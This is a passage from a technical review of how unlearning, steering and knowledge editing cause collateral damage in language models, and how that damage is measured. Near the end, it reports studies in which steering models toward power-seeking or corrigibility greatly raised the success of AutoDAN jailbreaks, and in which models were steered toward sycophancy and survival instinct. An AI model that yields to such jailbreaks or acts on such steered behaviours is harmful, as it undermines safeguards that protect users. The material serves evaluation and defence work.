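where r_q is the error on a retained example with input x_q. The error on the forgotten example grows by a constant factor per step, and the retained example receives a share of it proportional to the dot product x_q·x_f. Adding up T steps gives the expected squared error on the retained example, over and above that of a retrained model:

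excess error ≈ (x_q·x_f)² · [ ((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖² ]² · σ².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. With many training examples, deleting one barely changes the retrained model, so almost all of this excess comes from gradient ascent. The table gives the excess, in multiples of σ², for inputs of length one and η = 0.05.

| Cosine between retained and forgotten input | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
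|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

However long it runs, gradient ascent does 81 times as much damage to a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 as to one with a cosine of 0.1.

Training on the retain set only partly solves this. Dolgova and Stich analysed unlearning that gives the forgotten examples random labels while training on all the retained examples with their correct labels. In logistic regression with enough parameters to fit every example, this method restores the retrained model's predictions on every retained example, but not on new examples nearby.

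A model can have a perfect retention loss after unlearning and still reverse its answer to a nearby input, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the only retained input is (1, 0), with a correct score of 2, so the retrained model has weights (2, 0). The forgotten input is (0.8, 0.6), and random labels push its score to zero. Only the weights (2, −2.67) satisfy both conditions. The retained input still scores exactly 2, but a new input at (0.6, 0.8) now scores −0.93, a probability of 28%, when it should score 1.2, or 77%.

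Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern when they used unlearning to remove half of the couch pictures from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories. Accuracy was lower after gradient ascent than after retraining by 1.3 percentage points across all retained images, but by 33.1 points on the retained couches and 18.6 points on unseen couches.

They reduced the damage by replacing the random labels on the forget set with plausible predictions from a small second network, trained only on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones. The losses on retained and unseen couches were then 2.2 and 6.6 points. The published tests cover only image classifiers, and building a similar network for a language model's open-ended text would be harder.

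### Testing the nearest retained examples

If damage concentrates near the forget set, measuring accuracy there is a natural test. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) built such a test for a ten-category image classifier in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*. For each of 5,000 randomly chosen images to forget, they found the retained image of the same category whose internal representation was most similar to that of the forgotten image. Removing duplicates left 4,575 neighbours.

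Their baseline selects the 30% of parameters that matter most to the forget set, resets them to random values and retrains them on the retain set. They improved it by selecting parameters according to their importance to the forget set minus their importance to the retain set. This cut the gap to a retrained model from 0.31 to 0.04 percentage points on the neighbours and from 2.58 to 0.64 points on unseen test images.

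The improvement on the neighbours amounts to about 12 images, and the baseline had not harmed them especially, since its gap on the whole retain set was larger, at 0.49 points. This seems to contradict the findings on couches, but here the forgotten images were a random eighth of the data, so plenty of similar images remained. The neighbours were also part of the retraining data, which is where Dolgova and Stich argue the damage gets repaired. The much larger gap on unseen images fits that explanation. A more demanding test would use neighbours of the forget set that the retention term never covers.

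### Predicting damage before unlearning

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage from unlearning spreads in language models and tried to predict it. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject groups and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each group. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions.

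The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Llama. The researchers measured the drops in accuracy in a separate check, using multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity relative to the original | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 times | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.80 times | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 times | 2.9 |

The order was the same for every model and method, although NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity far less, by at most 65% even on the forget set. Damage therefore decreases with distance from the subject but still affects text outside it. Gradient ascent had no retention term here, which explains part of its effect on unrelated passages.

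Su and colleagues measured the damage to an evaluation set by dividing the logarithm of its perplexity increase by the same logarithm for the forget set. A value of 0 means that the evaluation set was unharmed, and 1 means that it was harmed as much as the forget set. They trained standard regression models to predict this ratio from 80 features of the two sets, such as their text lengths, vocabulary and position in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between the centres of the two sets in this space was the strongest single predictor.

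When the researchers held out each of nine subjects in turn, the best regression model explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the language model and unlearning method. The regression models performed less reliably on the tenth subject. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one type of regression model explained 87% of the variation in the test on the nine subjects but only 26% on the tenth.

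Su and colleagues recommend using the predictions to rank risky cases, but it is unclear how well the predictions do this. They report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, but a separate comparison on Llama, with the same kind of held-out test, gives 0.54 and 0.59. The predictor also needs the results of many earlier unlearning runs on the same model, so it could suit a company that handles a stream of deletion requests, but not a developer who wants to remove just one dangerous subject.

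### Retain data far from the forget set

Methods for removing dangerous knowledge often use retain data that are mostly unrelated to that knowledge. Li and colleagues collected retain texts on ordinary biology and computer security, but their unlearning method, CUT, worked better with WikiText, which consists of general Wikipedia articles. They explain that the more closely related texts made the model relearn the knowledge it was meant to forget. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WikiText for the same task.

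A small retention loss on such data shows only that the model still handles general text. In the simplified RMU example, a retain text with an overlap of 0.01 moves by just 0.009c. A harmless biology text with an overlap of 0.5 would move by 0.45c, but no term in the objective would measure this change.

CUT's results on Zephyr 7B match this. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while the overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores on college biology and college computer science were mostly preserved, but scores on virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the forgotten material, dropped sharply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT offers no way to determine exactly what to keep when WikiText is the retain set.

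Wybitul and colleagues held back articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which neither loss term covered. Gradient ascent damaged performance on these articles about four times less in the models that stored the target knowledge most separately, and the same was true of the retain set. Distant retain data may therefore be adequate when a model stores the target knowledge separately, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it does.

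The more closely the retain data resembles the forget data, the harder it is to remove one set of knowledge while keeping the other. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* cites a 20.8% overlap in individual words between the WMDP forget and retain texts on biology, and 27.5% for those on computer security. A retention term strong enough to protect everything these texts share may also protect what the developer wants to remove.

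*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) pairs hazardous requests with harmless ones from the same field, such as exploiting a software flaw and checking that a patch fixes it. Like AlphaEdit, the method projects weight changes away from protected directions, but it derives those directions from the harmless requests instead of general text. These directions account for 95% of the squared length of activations on the harmless requests. In the layers Ronchetti edited, they took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, so most of the space remained available for unlearning.

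In Qwen3.5-4B, this procedure reduced compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, while the model kept its full accuracy on the matched harmless ones. In Gemma-3-4B, it reduced compliance only from 30.6% to 23.3%. As with AlphaEdit, the model could still perform worse on inputs unlike those in the sample.

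## How collateral damage is measured

How much damage a study finds depends on what it compares in the edited and original models. Researchers can compare the models' activations, predictions, answers to set questions or written text. Comparing activations or predictions takes little compute and is precise, but it doesn't show how much a user would notice. Tests of answers and text are closer to what users care about, but they cover only a few abilities and have larger sampling errors.

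### Distance, KL divergence and perplexity

Activation distance uses only the model's internal states, so it requires no test questions. But it can predict harm poorly, as Aparin and Gaintseva found when they rotated activations.

Off-target KL directly measures an edit's effect on the model's predictions, and developers can compute it on any text, even text with no correct answer. But it covers only the texts and tokens they choose, and an average can hide damage concentrated in a few places, such as when conditional steering activates when it shouldn't on a small share of prompts.

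With perplexity, gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. If the original model gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/4 and the edited model gives them 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4 for both models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in compressed models, which store their weights at lower precision but are meant to behave like the original. On Wikipedia text, the changes in the tokens' log-probabilities looked like symmetric noise, which leaves the average unchanged.

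How much the increases and decreases in log-probability cancel out depends on the text. If the original model generated the text, the average drop in log-probability under the edited model estimates the KL divergence between the two models, whose true value is never negative. Perplexity on the original model's output is therefore a better test of closeness than perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

### Answer flips

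Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues call an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a flip. If a share l of all answers become wrong and a share g become right, then

change in accuracy = g − l, and flip rate = g + l.

Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

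Gains and losses balance, even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one, because models are less certain when they are wrong. For Llama-2-70B Chat on MMLU, the gap in probability between the two most likely options averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and compression changes 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. It loses 3 points, and if half of the changed wrong answers become right, it gains 3 points. Accuracy then stays at 60%, with a flip rate of 6%.

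Flips correlated closely with KL divergence (rank correlation 0.981 on MMLU). In the larger models, they also coincided with worse writing. Llama-2-70B Chat's MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression scheme. Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, though the change may not matter for a given use.

The same count works for edited models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports flips in each direction for steered reasoning models, in a case where accuracy barely changed. Some flips are unrelated to the edit, because answers can also change when the same model runs on different software or in different batches. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips above this background rate.

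### How many questions a capability budget needs

Flips also determine how precisely a benchmark can measure a change in accuracy. If both models answer the same n questions, the standard error of the change is

√( [ l + g − (g − l)² ] / n ).

The table assumes that 10% of answers flip, half in each direction, so the measured change is zero.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Lower end of the 95% interval (points) |
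|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.0 | −7.7 |
| 400 | 1.6 | −3.1 |
| 1,500 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| 13,000 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Suppose a developer accepts an edit only if the lower end of this interval shows a loss of at most 1 point. With 1,500 questions, an edit that doesn't change the model's true accuracy passes only if measured accuracy happens to rise by at least 0.6 points, which has a probability of about 23%. The probability of passing three such benchmarks with independent errors is about 1%. With a 3-point limit, these probabilities are about 96% and 88%. For this edit to have a 95% chance of passing one benchmark, the benchmark needs about 1,400 questions with a 3-point limit and 13,000 with a 1-point limit.

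### Raj's behaviour-capability frontier

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested how much steering fits within a capability budget. The experiments applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Strengthening and weakening each behaviour in each model gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj did the following:

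1. Build steering vectors from one part of the behaviour data, and use a second part to choose the layer.
2. At that layer, try coefficients between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
3. Choose the coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour for which the lower confidence bound on every benchmark stays within the budget. If no useful coefficient qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
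4. Freeze the setting, then test it on behaviour and benchmark questions that played no part in the choice.

A setting survived if the held-out data confirmed both the effect on behaviour and the limit on lost capability.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Survived both tests | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

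The effects on behaviour carried over well to held-out data, where the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.124 across all the frozen settings, compared with 0.125 on the data used for selection. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings passed the behaviour test, but only 9 passed the capability test. At the 3-point budget, 48 of 55 passed the behaviour test and 44 passed the capability test.

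Much of the failure at the 1-point limit could be sampling error. The held-out sets contained 1,500 questions each for MMLU and HellaSwag and 1,172 for ARC-Challenge. Even if only 2% of answers flipped, a setting with no true loss would fail at least one of the three benchmarks about half the time. Raj acknowledges that the 1-point limit is sensitive to sampling error. The selection rule makes failure even more likely because it picks the strongest setting that passes, and some of those settings pass only by luck. The results are therefore weak evidence that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point, but better evidence that many settings stay within 3 points on these benchmarks.

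Staying within the 3-point budget there didn't protect other abilities. Raj tested the settings chosen under that budget on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and WikiText-2, neither of which had influenced the choice. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, and WikiText-2 perplexity rose by 6.6%. Both kinds of damage tended to increase with relative dose, with rank correlations of 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for WikiText-2 loss.

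Only 14 of the 56 drops on GSM8K were clearly distinguishable from zero, because Raj used 64 problems. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, a drop has to exceed about 8 points to be distinguishable. The true threshold is probably higher, since Dutta and colleagues saw flip rates of 12% to 30% on GSM8K in compressed models. The other 42 cases don't show that the edits were safe. If accuracy in those cases hadn't changed on average, the 14 clear cases would have had to lose an average of 41 points to produce the overall figure. Either a few settings badly damaged the model's arithmetic, or many did moderate harm that the test was too small to confirm.

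### Neighbouring facts and untested skills

Damage is most likely on inputs similar to the edit, so some tests use only those inputs. In unlearning, for example, these are the retained examples closest to the forget set. For factual edits, the usual test is the specificity score, measured on neighbouring facts. But a normal specificity score doesn't show that the rest of the model still works.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In three of five combinations of model and editing method, including AlphaEdit on Qwen, accuracy on MMLU fell to chance while edit success stayed at 100% and scores on neighbouring facts looked normal. One likely reason is that the edit-success and neighbouring-fact scores compare the probabilities of two given answers, which a badly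 damaged model may still rank correctly. Anand estimated the key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made AlphaEdit and MEMIT less stable.

Scores on general benchmarks can also hold steady while a skill they don't test gets worse. A cautious form of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. Anand gave the model documents that agreed or disagreed with its stored answers about facts the edits hadn't targeted, and measured how strongly it favored one answer over the other. Ranking these decisions by confidence makes it possible to calculate the error rate when the model answers only a given share of the questions, starting with the most confident. Averaged over all shares, this error rate rose by 0.107 after the LoRA edits, compared with 0.005 after random weight changes of the same size.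 In a test with retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

The unchanged MMLU score is less precise than it looks. Anand's MMLU scores are all multiples of 1/400, which suggests that the test had 400 questions. If 10% of answers flipped on a test of that size, an unchanged score would be compatible with a true change of up to about 3 points. Perplexity can in principle hide changes, but here it rose from 9.8 to 29.0 while the MMLU score stayed the same.

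Choosing which neighbouring facts to test is also difficult. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four Qwen and Gemma models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. They then tested facts that the model had originally answered correctly and that were one to five links away in a graph built from Wikipedia. About 35% of these answers became wrong for most pairs of facts. Similarity between the names involved barely predicted which answers became wrong, with a correlation of 0.05. Facts whose answer appears in many other facts were more vulnerable, so a test based only on similar wording would miss much of the damage.

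This flip rate counts only losses, so random changes in answers raise it instead of cancelling out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave each model 50 unrelated questions to rule out a general collapse. If 10% of answers flip, the standard error on 50 questions is 4.5 points, so that check can detect a collapse but not a modest loss.

### Control directions

An edit may change a behaviour simply because it disrupts the model. Researchers test for this by comparing a steering vector with random vectors, usually of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, argue that the random vectors should instead cause the same off-target KL. For a unit vector v multiplied by a length c, the quadratic approximation gives an off-target KL of

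κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv,

where F is the Fisher information on neutral prompts. If s is the score for the target behaviour, then

change in s ≈ c(v·∇s) = √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

Matching the vectors' lengths fixes c but lets κ vary. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for the steering vector and 0.04 for a random vector. At equal length, the random vector causes only a hundredth of the off-target KL, so the comparison is unfair. The random vector must be ten times longer to disrupt neutral prompts equally, which also makes its effect on the behaviour ten times larger. Once κ is the same for both, any remaining difference depends on how much each vector changes the behaviour for a given amount of disruption.

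Luo and colleagues used this method to test a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They scaled it and 320 random vectors so that each caused an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. The steering vector moved the gap between the scores of the two answers by an average of 4.23 on 128 questions, and no random vector did better. But the random vectors moved the gap by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. A random vector is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so to a first approximation these effects should average zero. So disruption alone seems to move the gap in the desired direction on this test. Raj also matched random vectors on off-target KL and found an average effect close to zero, so this problem doesn't affect every behaviour.

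A stricter control keeps the original pairs of examples but reverses the difference within randomly chosen pairs before averaging. Four of the 320 vectors built this way outperformed the steering vector, so the steering vector failed the preset test. All four pointed in a similar direction to the steering vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, and a quarter of all 320 had cosines above 0.5. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines with the result, since a control that resembles the steering vector can't show much about whether the steering vector's direction is special.

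Luo and colleagues also look at the worst-affected questions, because a good average can hide items that moved the wrong way. They compare the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile, with the same statistic for the control vectors. For the sycophancy vector it was −1.50, so at least seven questions moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The vector failed this comparison against every type of control. They hadn't established how often a genuinely specific vector would pass, so they treat the result as a failure to prove specificity, not as proof that the vector lacks it. The worst cases are worth checking for off-target KL and lost accuracy too, for the same reason.

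Control prompts can be as informative as control directions. Luo and colleagues tested steering vectors in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on science facts, pairing each prompt in which the user gave a wrong answer with a matching one in which the user was right. They scored each model with two methods, which gave four cases. Steering improved the score in all four when the user was wrong, so all four would have looked like successes if the test had included only mistaken users. In three of them, steering also lowered the score when the user was right, so the model seemed to have become more likely to disagree with users whether or not they were right.

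Anand found that random weight changes of the same size as the edits left perplexity almost unchanged, at 9.9. This makes them a weak control, for the same reason as random vectors matched on length, so Anand added random changes of five increasing strengths. The strongest cut MMLU accuracy to 37.25%, compared with 60.5% for MEMIT, but harmed the model's judgement of documents less than MEMIT did. This is much better evidence that the editing itself caused the harm.

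### Free-form text

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still write badly, as with the incoherent text that Suresh and Hariharan found after AlphaEdit. The kind of damage also changes with the strength of the edit. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) steered the sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity of summaries in thirteen models. Quality fell substantially when the steering vector was multiplied by more than 2. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news in a summary steered towards positive sentiment, and began to repeat words only at higher strengths. A check for repetition or fluency would therefore miss the invented facts, which are probably worse for a reader who trusts the summary.

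Raj's settings also gave different results in free-form answers. A language model rated the answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, without knowing which model or setting had produced each answer.

| Behaviour | Steered to weaken it | Unsteered | Steered to strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

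Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered it, which may be a sign of general disruption. The scores also leave out the most obvious failures, because Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of three answers before the rating. Each of these sets, all from Llama 3.1, had at least one answer that was unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

Automatic ratings need checking too. Luo and colleagues compared a language model's ratings with those of three people and got an F1 score of 0.56, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance. So they based their main conclusions about free-form answers on the human ratings. Raj didn't check the ratings against human judgement.

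Small disturbances can also accumulate over a long answer. *VERS* (2026) adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to make reasoning models more concise. Shorter answers could mean that the method worked or that the model broke down and stopped early. To find out which, the researchers compared early and late paragraphs and ran the same 789 answers through the model with and without the edit. The earlier edits changed the predictions for later tokens very little.

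*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far. It applies SteerScope, a set of 15 measures, to 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, varying the strength of each adjustable method and comparing the resulting trade-offs. Any activation edit that expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did also caused more side effects overall. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the target effect often persisted while relevance and fluency got worse, so tests in English alone can underestimate the damage.

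### Safety behaviour

Safety training is easy to disturb because its effects show up only on certain requests. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination or away from social bias. They used 17 datasets to see what else changed. Their measure of unintended change, called entanglement, is

√( (1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)² ),

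where the sum runs over the n datasets outside the target. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. Changes of 6, −6, 0 and 0 points average zero but give an entanglement of 4.2. Sampling error also raises this measure. With 250 questions per dataset and 10% flips, an edit with no true effect on accuracy would have an entanglement of about 2 points.

Reasoning scores stayed stable, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours (such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation), moral judgement and political views changed most. Entanglement for the most affected category was above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other two models. A developer who tested only reasoning would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects.

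By default, Siu and colleagues rejected steering vectors that caused a large KL divergence on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled, which is good evidence that limiting off-target KL helps. Substantial changes remained even with the filter, which measured KL divergence at only one token per prompt, on instructions that don't test most of the behaviours that changed.

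Testing a model with jailbreaks reveals damage that plain requests miss. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, steered three models towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which directly concerns harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering raised the success rate of harmful requests by 1.4 percentage points when they were worded plainly, but by 36.7 points with AutoDAN, a program that searches for effective jailbreaks.

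They then looked for a way to remove the harm from the steering vector v. Their method learns a unit vector r, subtracts the part of v that lies along it, and restores the original length:

v → v − (r·v)r, rescaled to length ‖v‖.

It chooses r to preserve refusals of harmful requests, while limiting how much the steering effect changes and how often the model refuses harmless requests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over all behaviours and attack types, with the worst combination of behaviour and attack type in brackets.

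| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original effect on average, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of the vector that harms safety is largely separate from the part that does the steering. So a safer vector with a similar effect exists, but the correction may also add something to the vector as it removes the harmful part. If v is (1, 0) and r is (0.71, 0.71), the subtraction gives (0.5, −0.5), whose second coordinate is no longer zero. The new vector might therefore push the model towards refusal, which would explain why the steered Qwen models resisted attacks better than the unsteered ones.

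In Llama-3.1-8B, removing both limits cut successful attacks to slightly below the unsteered level, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. A low attack success rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the refusal rate on harmless requests.

### A minimum test set

The evidence supports the following minimum for any edit that a developer plans to use:

1. Freeze the edit and the acceptable losses before the final tests, and run those tests on questions that played no part in choosing the edit.
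2. Measure off-target KL over many tokens of the original model's own answers, including code, mathematics and several languages. Report the worst 5% of prompts as well as the average.
3. Give both models the same multiple-choice questions, and report flips in each direction along with accuracy. With 10% flips, a 3-point budget needs about 1,500 questions per benchmark and a 1-point budget about 13,000. Run the original model twice to find the background flip rate.
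4. Include a task that requires worked answers and had no influence on the edit, such as GSM8K. With 20% flips, 1,000 problems give a standard error of 1.4 points.
5. Test facts or skills related to the edit, both by similarity and by factual links, and let the model write its own answers.
6. Collect long free-form answers and count the ones that never end as failures. Check facts as well as fluency, and have people rate a sample to validate any automatic ratings.
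7. Test harmful requests both plainly and with several kinds of jailbreak, and report the worst result. Test harmless requests that sound dangerous at the same time.
8. Compare the edit with random edits that cause the same off-target KL, and with a simple prompt if one could achieve the same goal.

A developer who edits the model again has to repeat the tests. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that a fact erased from a small Qwen model partly returned after the researchers removed two unrelated ones. The erased fact's negative log-probability rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after the first edit, then fell to 4.85 after the later removals.

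## Why damage is sometimes sudden and sometimes hidden

An edit's harm is often out of proportion to its size. A steering vector may have few side effects at one strength but ruin the model's text at a slightly higher one. Correcting a single fact can destroy a model that tolerates thousands of other corrections. Other edits remove an ability without lowering any score that developers check.

### How a smooth decline can look sudden

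Xu and colleagues attribute the damage from strong edits to states leaving the region that normal activations occupy. They express how well the later layers can process an edited state as a validity D between 0 and 1. For an edit of positive strength m,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p).

Here m₀ is the strength at which the edited state comes closest to the normal region. The constant L sets how far the state can move before validity falls, and p sets how steeply it falls. Negative strengths have their own three constants. If P is the probability of a competent answer, its log-odds are

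ln( P / (1 − P) ) = β · D(m) + b.

Validity changes gradually, but converting log-odds into a probability can turn a gradual change into a steep drop. The table uses m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 2, β = 8 and b = −4.

| Edit strength | Validity | Probability of a competent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2% |

Someone who tests edits only at strengths up to 0.5 would see almost no damage, but at a strength of 2 the model nearly always fails.

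Xu and colleagues fitted this formula to 42 combinations of model, dataset and editing method, and it accounted for 96% to 99% of the variation in competence. A similar formula for the target concept accounted for 83% to 99%. These results establish the shape of the decline but don't show that the region exists, because the researchers estimated m₀ from the same curves instead of measuring how far any activation was from such a region.

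### Plateaus and boundaries in activation space

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for abrupt changes directly. They recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer for two prompts, giving states A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replaced A with A + α(B − A), and measured how far the model's final state moved as α rose from 0 to 1.

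One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". The output barely changed at first, jumped partway between the two, and then barely changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues call areas where the output hardly changes stable regions. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models showed almost no jump. The team saw similar patterns in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

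Both ends of this path are states the model produces naturally, so crossing the boundary leads to a normal prediction for a different prompt rather than gibberish. The experiment shows that a small extra push can change predictions abruptly, but not that the push breaks the model.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) that the distance to the boundary depends on the direction of the push. In six models, including Gemma-2-9B, they rotated early-layer states without changing the states' length. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer crossed a threshold. The models were more sensitive to directions that represent a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two such directions.

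This difference is small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe it with an exponent p, which would be 2 if single concepts had no special effect and was about 2.3 for concept directions. If two concepts cross the threshold at the same small angle, an equal mixture has to turn further by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), or about 5%. Sensitivity varied far more between individual directions. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least. An angle that is safe for one steering vector may therefore be far too large for another.

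Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated a model's internal state through a circle and measured how fast a later state changed. The later state changed slowly near natural activations and quickly between them, so a barrier of rapid change separated most pairs of natural activations. Artificial activations with the same average and covariance had no such barrier between them. A natural pair had a higher barrier than an artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time.

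Finlayson and colleagues argue that steering works by moving a state from one slow area, or basin, to another, and that it can fail when the state stops short of the new basin or overshoots it. To test this, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing a separate strength for each token so that the token's state landed in the neighbouring basin.

| Choice of strength | Non-Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese tokens, other web text |
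|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Set for each token | 10.6% | 6.6% |

Aiming for the basin helped, but most of the improvement came from tuning a single fixed strength. The test measured only the script of the next token, so it is unknown whether landing in a basin also protects the model's other abilities.

An edited state may also lack the plateau that protects natural states. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from a sparse autoencoder's features have no plateaus. Keeping edited states within the normal range of averages and covariances, as In-Distribution Steering does, may therefore not be enough to keep them on a plateau. Nobody has tested this on steered states.

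### Collapse after a single ROME edit

The most severe sudden failures came from ROME. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used it to apply each of the 21,919 edits in the CounterFact dataset to a fresh copy of the model, and counted a collapse when perplexity exceeded 1,000. The table shows how many edits caused a collapse and the effects of the worst one. In PIQA, the model chooses between two answers to a question about everyday physics, so guessing gives 50%. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

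| Model | Collapsing edits | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 → 179,838 | 71% → 53% | 45% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50 → 184,391 | 75% → 52% | 61% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 37 → 7,751 | 78% → 51% | 68% → 0.1% |

In a follow-up, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced these failures to ROME's code. ROME's formula calls for the averaged key k̄, computed with other text before the subject. In some places, the code used the key k₀ of the bare prompt instead:

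D = (v\* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀).

The denominator is always positive when its two keys are the same, but it can be close to zero when they differ, which makes the update very large. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that collapsed the model and 9.60 for normal edits, while the numerator was only about twice as large for the collapsing edits.

In the earlier example with C = diag(100, 1), let the averaged key be (1, 1) and the bare key be (2, 0). The denominator is then 0.02 instead of 1.01. The table gives the change in output for several keys as a multiple of the intended change.

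| Key | Mismatched keys | Averaged key throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bare subject, (2, 0) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Subject after other text, (1, 1) | 50.5 | 1 |
| Common key, (10, 0) | 5 | 0.10 |
| Rare key, (0, 1) | 50 | 0.99 |

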